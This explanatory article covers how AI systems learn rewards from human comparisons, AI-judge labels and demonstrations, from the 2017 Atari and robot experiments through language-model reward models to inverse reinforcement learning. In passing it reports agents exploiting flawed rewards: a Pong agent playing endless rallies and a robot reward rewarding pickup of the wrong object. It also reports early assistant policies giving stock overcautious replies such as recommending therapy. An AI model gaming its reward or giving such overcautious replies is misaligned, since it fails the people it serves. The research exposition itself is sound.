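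Torne and colleagues drop ties, which loses the information that two clips are equally good. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each made 50 comparisons on each of two simulated robot tasks and had to pick a winner every time. Forced choices between equal clips should split about evenly and lead to the same gap of zero, but only after enough people have judged similar pairs, because a single forced answer pushes the network in an arbitrary direction.

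### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on two sets of tasks, which needed different amounts of feedback.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Length of a clip | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Collected before policy training | A quarter of the total | 500 |
| Reward network | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers and one of 64 units, applied to the last four frames |

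Contractors did most of the judging. They received one or two sentences about the task and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip makes little sense to someone who has never seen the game. The 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps of each Atari agent's training, or about half a percent. In the published abstract, Christiano and colleagues put the share of interactions that people judged lower, at about 0.1 percent.

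The program trained three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and held out about 37 percent of the data to check each one. If the held-out loss rose above 1.5 times the training loss, the network was overfitting, and the program strengthened the regularisation. If the ratio fell below 1.1, the program relaxed it. The final reward was the average of the three networks' outputs. Because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, the program normalised each network's output before averaging, then normalised the average before passing it to the policy.

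The program also used the three networks to choose which pairs people compared. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner of every pair, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The idea is that a label adds little information if the networks already agree on the winner. However, Christiano and colleagues called the method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. One plausible reason is that the networks also disagree about pairs that people find confusing.

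The labelling rate fell during training, reaching half its initial value once a robot had taken 2 million steps. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early on and kept some labels for behaviour that appeared later. For Atari, the reward network trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips of clumsy play would not outweigh newer ones.

Performance on the hidden true reward varied a lot by task. On the robots other than Ant, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as labels from a program that knew the true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful hint. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

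On Atari games, agents trained with 3,300 program-generated labels came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40 percent fewer program-generated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated labels on a few stages of play. Each task had only one run with human labels, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robots, so small differences between tasks mean little.

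The team also tested variants that each changed one part of the method. In one, a program gave the exact total reward of each clip and the network learned to predict that number. On the robots this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though an exact number contains more information, probably because rewards varied widely in size and were hard to fit. On Atari, where the program reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Another variant compared single moments instead of clips, and would have needed far more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips gave the network more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what they were watching, so the team chose the shortest clips for which this no longer took up most of the judging time.

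The backflip had no true score to compare with. With the settings unchanged, the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The team also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in Enduro to stay level with other cars. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye, so these cases show that the method can teach a behaviour nobody has written a reward for, but they don't show how reliably it does so.

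The clearest failure was the Pong agent that played endless rallies after the team had collected all the labels at the start. The labels came from the program and matched the true reward exactly, so human error cannot explain the failure. The agent failed because the labels covered only its early behaviour and not the rallies it learned later.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing for an Atari run cost about \$25 and that 5,000 labels cost \$36 at the US minimum wage. Later work reduced the number of labels needed. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, the 2021 system PEBBLE let the agent explore before it received any feedback, and recalculated the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward network changed. Without that step, an algorithm that reuses old experience would keep learning from outdated rewards.

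### Comparisons for real robots

A simulated robot can practise for millions of steps, but a real one wears out, breaks things and needs someone to reset the table between attempts. By 2026 researchers had responded by starting from vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, and by trying to learn more from each comparison.

Torne and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry loss but asked labellers to compare behaviour on several qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. A labeller watches two full videos of a robot and judges them separately on qualities such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. In some tasks, the labeller also writes the list of qualities. The reward network, built on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, takes a video and the name of a quality and returns a score for that quality. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of videos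 and produced more than 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall verdict, because labellers made several judgements from one viewing.

The policy learns to imitate recorded attempts while reading the scores that each attempt received, and at test time the researchers give it high target scores. They do not train it to maximise the scores by trial and error, because that would take too long on a real arm. On four real tasks (moving toast, setting a table, folding shorts and putting a cube in a bowl), this method beat the next-best one by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 trials per method. For three of the four tasks, the team collected enough overall verdicts to match the number of labels, so extra data is unlikely to explain the gain there. The advantage was less clear in simulation. On a task of sorting two objects, the success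 rate was 84 percent with the separate questions and 79 percent with the same number of overall verdicts, a difference within the margin of error.

The learned rewards also show the problem of assigning credit to steps. In one table-setting video, the network trained on overall verdicts gave a large reward near the end, although the robot had not just completed anything. The network trained on separate qualities gave rewards around when the robot put down the plates, cup and cutlery. This is only one video, but it is consistent with how the loss works. An overall verdict pushes the predicted reward for every step equally, while a verdict on "placement of the cup" gives the network a better chance of finding the steps that matter.

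Such methods still need people to judge each new task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, tried to build one reward model for many robots and tasks, using comparisons that no person had to make. Their dataset has over a million recorded attempts from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. They turned it into pairs with known winners in three ways:

- a successful attempt beats a failed or less complete attempt at the same task;
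- an attempt at the requested task beats an attempt at a different one;
- a video played forwards beats the same video with a stretch run in reverse.

A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters takes both videos together as input and predicts which one is preferred. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, it outputs the probability directly instead of computing it from the difference between two separate scores. It also learns to estimate how far along the task is, from 0 to 1, and whether the robot has finished. These two estimates serve as the reward when a robot learns, and the comparisons are used to improve them.

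The comparisons seem to help. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected 976 new videos and measured how well Robometer ranked failed, partial and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Trained only to estimate progress, the model scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The best earlier reward model, RoboReward, scored 0.50. On a real robot arm, practice with Robometer's rewards raised success at a simple task from 20 to 85 percent in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 percent, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each success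 rate comes from only 20 test trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

An independent test gave more mixed results. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled for which parts of the task were complete at each moment. Robometer was good at picking out successful attempts, and the top-scoring tenth of the videos contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. It was much worse at detecting setbacks within an attempt. Its progress score fell in only 26 percent of the moments when the robot had lost progress, and most of the drops in the score were false alarms. No system in the test tracked setbacks reliably. Placing an object in the wrong spot was especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.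 Liang, Lin and colleagues also point out that training on reversed videos teaches a model that running backwards is bad, while real setbacks, such as dropping a cup, happen in forward time.

This matters more for training a policy on a reward at every step than for choosing the best of several finished attempts. Choosing requires only the final scores to be in the right order, but training requires the score to fall when things go wrong, which is what these models do worst.

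General-purpose models have also become competitive with specialised reward models. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was given a fixed prompt and two moments from a video. It detected 36 percent of the setbacks, with fewer false alarms than Robometer. *D&A* (2026) has a general-purpose model describe a video and then assess it. Using GPT-6 Astra, this method scored 0.714 on Robometer's own test videos, against 0.648 for Robometer. Neither general-purpose model was specially trained as a robot reward model.

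General models can also replace the labeller, while a smaller network does the scoring. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) traces this approach to RL-VLM-F, in which a vision-language model compared pairs of images and a Bradley-Terry network was trained on its answers. The paper has the model rank several attempts at once, since a full ranking holds more information than the same number of separate pairs. Each query still takes time and money, and the models often give no answer when two clips look alike. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart, whereas the 2017 method chose pairs only by disagreement between networks. The system reached 88.9 percent average success on manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 points above the methods they compared it with, and learned three tasks entirely on a real two-armed robot.

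## How is a language model turned into a reward model?

Engineers start from a language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text and change its last layer to output a score. They then train it with the same Bradley-Terry loss used for robots. A network trained from scratch would have to learn language from the comparisons alone, which would take more comparisons than anyone could collect.

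### From next-word scores to one number

A language model splits text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each one, called a *hidden state*, which summarises that token and everything before it. When the model writes, its final layer turns the latest hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next. To build a reward model, engineers remove this layer and put in one that computes a single number:

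$$r_\theta(x,y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}}(x,y) + b.$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the new layer adds 4,097 parameters to a model that already has billions. Training usually adjusts the language model's original parameters as well.

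The layer uses the last token's hidden state because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. A score taken halfway through an answer would not reflect a mistake in the second half. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives code for this default design. Programs process responses in batches and pad the shorter ones to equal length, so the code has to find the last real token of each response.

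To train on one comparison, the program runs the prompt through the network twice, once with the preferred response and once with the rejected one, and applies the loss to the difference between the two scores. Developers usually go through the data only once because these models overfit quickly. After training, the network can score a single response without comparing it to another.

### What the starting model contributes

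The size of the starting model largely determines how much computing the reward model needs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score every response the policy writes. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could predict choices better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computing. Stability also mattered because the team used the reward model's parameters as the starting point for the value function. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model led to equally strong policies.

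The starting model's knowledge also limits what the reward model can judge. A network that has never learned a fact cannot tell a correct answer about it from a false one stated confidently. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes starting the reward models from the chat models so that both would have the same knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results from several starting models, but these were all versions of GPT-3, so their comparison doesn't test what happens when the policy has much more knowledge than the reward model.

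Larger starting models generally predict choices better, though not for every kind of judgement. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. Larger models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers. On questions with a definite answer, improvement appeared only in the larger models, and on matters of taste there was no clear trend. This may be because knowledge helps a model check facts but is little help in predicting which style a particular group of people likes.

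The choice of starting model can also matter, even between models of the same size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, one starting from Llama 3.1 and the other from Qwen3. The Llama-based model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, and the Qwen-based model averaged 79.3.

### InstructGPT and the ranking of several responses

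InstructGPT's reward model became the template for later ones. About 40 contractors labelled responses to 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them written by OpenAI's customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses instead of comparing just two. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking nine responses takes much less reading than comparing 36 separate pairs.

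These pairs are not independent, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network overfitted in a single pass, since it was updating on the same text up to eight times. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. Each response then goes through the network once and contributes to one update. The averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

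Pairs of the contract labellers who produced the training data agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons. To test the reward model on new people, the team divided the labellers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labellers they had trained on and 69.6 percent of the choices made by the new group. So the models had learned more than the habits of individual labellers.

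A model that always predicted the majority view could be right more often than one labeller predicting another, so the reward model had not necessarily reached the human limit. With 72.6 percent agreement between labellers, such a model would be right between 73 and 84 percent of the time. The figure would be 73 percent if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84 percent if every pair were equally contentious.

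### Calibration and weekly renewal

Bai, Jones and colleagues describe similar work at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They called their reward models "preference models" and trained seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and chose between two responses at each turn.

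The team checked whether the scores could be read as probabilities. They grouped held-out pairs by the gap between their scores and counted how often the crowdworkers had picked the higher-scored response. For a model trained only on helpfulness, these frequencies closely followed the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its score gaps implied.

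If a preference model is well calibrated, a policy's gain in score predicts how often people will prefer its responses to those of its earlier version. But this holds only for responses like those in the data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, and the preference models were less accurate at comparing two of these, partly because such pairs are harder to tell apart and partly because the data contained few of them.

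Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the reward-learning loop roughly weekly for about five weeks, adding the new comparisons to the old ones. They used several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike. The final preference model was right on 74 percent of test pairs from the original assistant but only 67 percent of pairs from the newest policies, which suggests that the newer pairs were harder to judge.

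The updated policies were better, but they were also trained with more data and better settings, so the team ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the original assistant, and the other drew equally on three stages of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Some doubt remains because the crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved.

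Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for *Llama 2*, more than a million in all. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a data company typically delivers comparisons over six weeks, a smaller contract costs about \$500,000, and much of the early data is too poor to use. The schedule also puts pressure on developers, because comparisons of an old policy's responses become less useful while the developers fix their training code.

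### Centring the scores

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a single amount so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. This sets an overall zero point but does not remove the differences in zero point between prompts.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) needed a stronger remedy because it combined several reward models. Taking the lowest of their scores makes no sense if each model has added a different constant. The paper therefore added a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores:

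$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{logistic}\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) + r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Scores of 6 and 5 predict the same choice as scores of 0.5 and −0.5. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is 1.21 for the first pair and zero for the second, so training moves the scores towards zero without changing the gap.

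A centred score is closer to a comparison with the typical response to that prompt in the data than to an absolute measure of quality, because the penalty pulls the average score of the two responses to zero even when both are bad. Opinions differ on whether the penalty is worth using. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) used it for a model that scores mathematical reasoning, and reports that it helped to separate good responses from bad ones. *BaseReward* (2025), which built a reward model for images and text, tried several strengths of the penalty and left it out of the final recipe.

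### Margins for clear preferences

A plain comparison doesn't record whether the better response won narrowly or easily. The annotators for *Llama 2* also chose one of four labels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The loss then included a margin $m$, which was larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{logistic}\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

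Suppose the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 and its gradient with respect to the gap has size 0.27. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient has size 0.5, so training pushes the two scores apart more strongly. However, the gap no longer translates directly into the probability of a choice, because the logistic function now applies to the gap minus the margin.

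The margin made the helpfulness model somewhat more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear winner, which were already the easiest. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the model correctly judged 81 percent of the "significantly better" pairs and 55 percent of the "negligibly better" ones. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less with scaling. Bai and colleagues also recorded the strength of each preference, but used it only to discard the weakest preferences.

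### One reward model or two?

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when a user asks for a poison recipe. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness when they produced training data, and left the conflict for later work. Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a preference model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds together largely solved this problem, and the mixture worked better with larger models.

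To collect harmlessness data for Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the *more* harmful response at each turn, so the conversations contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Early in the project, policies trained on this data gave stock replies, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have people choose the better response instead.

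Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test data, 89 percent of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe responses, so the prompt tags mattered. Meta then rescaled the combined scores to a standard mean and spread to keep them in proportion to the KL penalty.

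With two reward models, developers can change the balance between the aims without collecting new comparisons, but they have to write a rule that combines the models' scores. With a single model, the balance depends on the mixture of training data and is harder to see.

### Labels from AI judges

Because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, many developers use a language model to compare responses. The model is given instructions, a prompt and two responses, and its verdict becomes a label for training an ordinary reward model. Developers often randomise the order of the responses so that a bias towards the first one doesn't distort the data. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that many new projects rely on AI feedback instead.

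Some preference pairs can be labeled without a judge. For a mathematics problem, a correct solution is preferred over an incorrect one. A program can also ask a model for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that condition, and label the first poem as the preferred response to the request that includes the condition.

A reward model learns little from such pairs if the worse response is obviously worse. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built a dataset of 82,000 pairs, part of it from people and part generated. For the generated pairs, a stronger model wrote the bad response and a weaker model wrote the good one. One method gave the stronger model a slightly different question, so that it wrote a fluent answer that didn't address the original one. A reward model can't rank these pairs correctly just by preferring polished writing.

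### Filtering 40 million comparisons

Liu and colleagues applied human and AI labelling on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They trained eight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss without a margin or centring. The best of these still led all open reward models on seven benchmarks when they appeared in July 2025.

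The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round:

1. People carefully labelled a small "gold" set. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have code executed to see if it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trained a reward model on a larger "silver" set labelled by language models, and tested it on the gold set.
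3. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, a program found up to eight similar pairs among the unchecked data. It found fewer for pairs that the model got right, for example four if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6 and one if it gave 0.9.
4. Several language models labelled these new pairs by vote, with similar gold pairs in front of them as examples.

The second stage used two filters and no human labelers. The first filter kept every pair whose original label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far, and sent the others to the AI judges. The second used another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. It kept a pair if the original label matched this model's prediction and also matched either the judges' verdict or the best reward model's prediction. Such filters can approve labels that repeat the reward model's mistakes. The human-checked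 data reduces this risk but covers only a small part of the collection.

Filtering made a large difference. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the team's small starting dataset did not improve the score, while adding filtered pairs kept raising it. A model trained on only 290,000 pairs from the filtered collection beat the best earlier open model, which had about nine times as many parameters. The team also reversed the labels of some discarded pairs and put them back, which raised the average score of the largest Llama-based model from 85.8 to 88.6, apparently because many of the rejected labels were the wrong way round.

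The team ran smaller tests on the first round to find out which part of the process mattered. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points. Another test varied the help given to the human annotators.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
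|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The human labels were valuable mainly because people checked the answers. Unaided judgements gained 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that could come from giving annotators a different batch of pairs. Judgements made with tools and notes, which were no longer purely human, gained eight times as much.

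Even with good public data, developers still need fresh comparisons. Most public pairs contain responses from older models, and Lambert cites research showing that comparisons of responses from the model being trained, or a closely related one, are particularly important for reinforcement learning.

### Weighting comparisons instead of discarding them

A filter either keeps a pair or drops it, but a noisy pair may still be useful. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that multiplies each pair's loss by a learned weight. The method needs a small set of trusted comparisons from the area of interest. It trains a reward model, measures the model's loss on the trusted set and calculates, for each training pair, how that loss would change if the pair had counted slightly more. It then raises the weights of pairs that would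 lower the loss, lowers the weights of pairs that would raise it, and repeats the process.

The test used about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding. On a separate test set from the same area, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful for this area. The typical probability the model gave to the right choice rose from 52 to 57 percent, which is a clear improvement but still modest accuracy. In a comparison with methods that keep only the most useful pairs, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best alternative.

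Weighting also made AI labels more useful. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The mixture did no better than the human data alone when all pairs counted equally, but it did better than either source when the weights were learned. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that AI labels add little until human judgements guide their use.

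The method requires a lot of compute. It took at least four complete training runs to offer a better trade-off between compute and accuracy than the alternatives. However, weights learned on a model with half a billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion, so developers can learn the weights on a small model and reuse them on larger ones. A simple rule that computes a pair's weight from its text worked about as well as a separate weight for each pair, and it can also be applied to comparisons collected later.

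## How is a reward learned from demonstrations?

A demonstration shows what to do but contains no scores, so a program has to work backwards to find a reward function that would lead someone to behave as the demonstrator did. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning and often call the demonstrator the *expert*. Recovering the reward is useful because it can apply in situations the demonstration doesn't cover. A recording of someone steering the corridor robot to the door is useful only in that corridor, while a reward for reaching the door also works in a building with a different layout.

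### Why a reward of zero fits every demonstration

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Suppose a task has a finite number of states, and let $a_1$ stand for the expert's action in each of them. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

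$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

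If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero, so every policy is optimal. A robot that walks to the door is optimal under this reward, and so is a robot that spins on the spot. More sensible rewards also fit the walk to the door, including 1 point for arriving, 10 points for arriving, or a point for being anywhere in the east half of the building. More demonstrations of the same walk would not rule out any of these rewards.

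Among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, Ng and Russell's method looks for one that makes the expert's action better than the next-best action by as much as possible. It limits the size of the rewards and adds a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds such a reward efficiently. The method rejects the zero reward because it creates no gap between actions. But these preferences are rules of thumb, and a real expert's second-best option may not be much worse than the best one. The method also assumes that the expert never makes mistakes.

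### Maximum entropy: better trajectories are more likely

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that a program can learn to perform nearly as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the time a journey takes and the number of turns. If a policy has the same average feature totals as the expert, it earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. However, many policies can match these averages, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

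Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that still matches the expert's averages. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference that the demonstrations don't support. Let $f_\tau$ be the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$ and $\tilde f$ the expert's average totals. The problem is to maximise

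$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

The usual method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero. This gives $\log P(\tau) = \theta^\top f_\tau + \text{constant}$, where $\theta$ holds the multipliers for the features, and therefore

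$$P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\tau'}}.$$

The multipliers act as reward weights, because $\theta^\top f_\tau$ is the return of the trajectory. Each extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model now allows for expert mistakes and treats large ones as less likely than small ones. A zero reward no longer explains every set of demonstrations, because it implies that the expert chooses uniformly at random among all trajectories.

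This formula is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. If an expert who follows it has only two trajectories to choose from, the probability of choosing the first is the logistic function of the difference in their returns. A demonstration is then like a comparison in which the expert chooses among all possible trajectories instead of two.

To fit the weights, a program makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood is $\theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

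$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) f_\tau,$$

the expert's feature averages minus those of the current model. If the expert makes fewer turns than the model predicts, the weight on turns goes down. Learning stops when the averages match. When actions have certain outcomes, as on a road network, the log-likelihood has no inferior local peaks where the search could get stuck.

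### One update by hand

Suppose a driver has three routes to work and made ten trips. The two features are minutes and hard turns.

| Route | Minutes | Hard turns | Trips | Probability before the update | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The driver's averages are 1.8 minutes and 0.7 turns. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route the same probability, and its averages are 2 minutes and 1 turn. The gradient is therefore $(1.8 - 2,\; 0.7 - 1) = (-0.2, -0.3)$, and a step of size 1 makes this the new $\theta$. The returns become −0.8 for route A, −0.4 for B and −0.9 for C. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum gives the last column.

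The model's averages are now 1.97 minutes and 0.86 turns, closer to the driver's but still too high, so the next update lowers both weights again. The weights settle at about −0.96 per minute and −0.83 per turn, where the model reproduces the driver's 3, 6 and 1 trips out of ten. The learned reward penalizes one hard turn about as much as 52 seconds of driving, although the driver never stated this trade-off.

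A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues works backwards from the destination, summing the exponentiated returns of all the ways to continue from each road segment. These sums give the probability of each turn at each junction. A second pass works forwards from the start and calculates the expected number of times each segment is used under the model, which is enough to compute the gradient.

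Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for the fastest route. The model's route matched at least 90 percent of the distance on 53 percent of trips, compared with 43 percent for the fastest route and 51 percent for the best competing method.

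The closest competing method assigned probabilities to each action separately, based on the best route available after it. Suppose three routes are equally good, and one turn leads to two of them while another turn leads to the third. That method gives the third route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The maximum entropy method gives each route a probability of one third because it compares complete routes.

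### Training a reward against a discriminator

The taxi model needed a map and a list of features chosen by hand. A robot with many joints has neither, and summing over all its possible movements is impossible. Adversarial methods replace the sum with samples from a policy that they train at the same time. The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It uses a second network, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that an action in a given state came from the expert and not from the policy. Training repeats four steps:

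1. The current policy acts, and the program records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier on a mixture of expert and policy behaviour.
3. The program turns the discriminator's output into a reward, which is higher for behaviour that looks more like the expert's.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with this reward.

Suppose the expert steps forward 90 percent of the time in one state of the corridor and stands still otherwise, while the policy does each half the time. If both visit the state equally often, the best discriminator gives stepping forward a score of $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$ and standing still a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$, so the reward favours stepping forward. As the policy improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. When the policy also steps forward 90 percent of the time, the discriminator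 can only guess, and both actions score 0.5.

GAIL ends with a good policy but no usable reward. Its discriminator measures only the difference between the expert and the current policy. When that difference disappears, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A new robot trained on this output would receive the same reward for everything it did.

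Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the information by changing the form of the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is already known, so $f$ is the only part of $D$ that has to be learned. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $e^{f}$ to equal the expert's action probability. In the corridor example, $f$ ends at $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$ for stepping forward and $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$ for standing still, so the reward still distinguishes the two actions.

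This $f$ is the optimal advantage, in a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for keeping its entropy high. It works well in the original environment because it rates each action by whether the expert would take it there. If a wall moves, it still rewards the old path. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

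where $s'$ is the next state. The two $h$ terms are a potential shaping, and they can absorb whatever depends on the layout of the training environment. The function $g$ is the reward to keep. It depends only on the state, because a $g$ that could also depend on the action might simply learn the advantage and leave $h$ with nothing to absorb.

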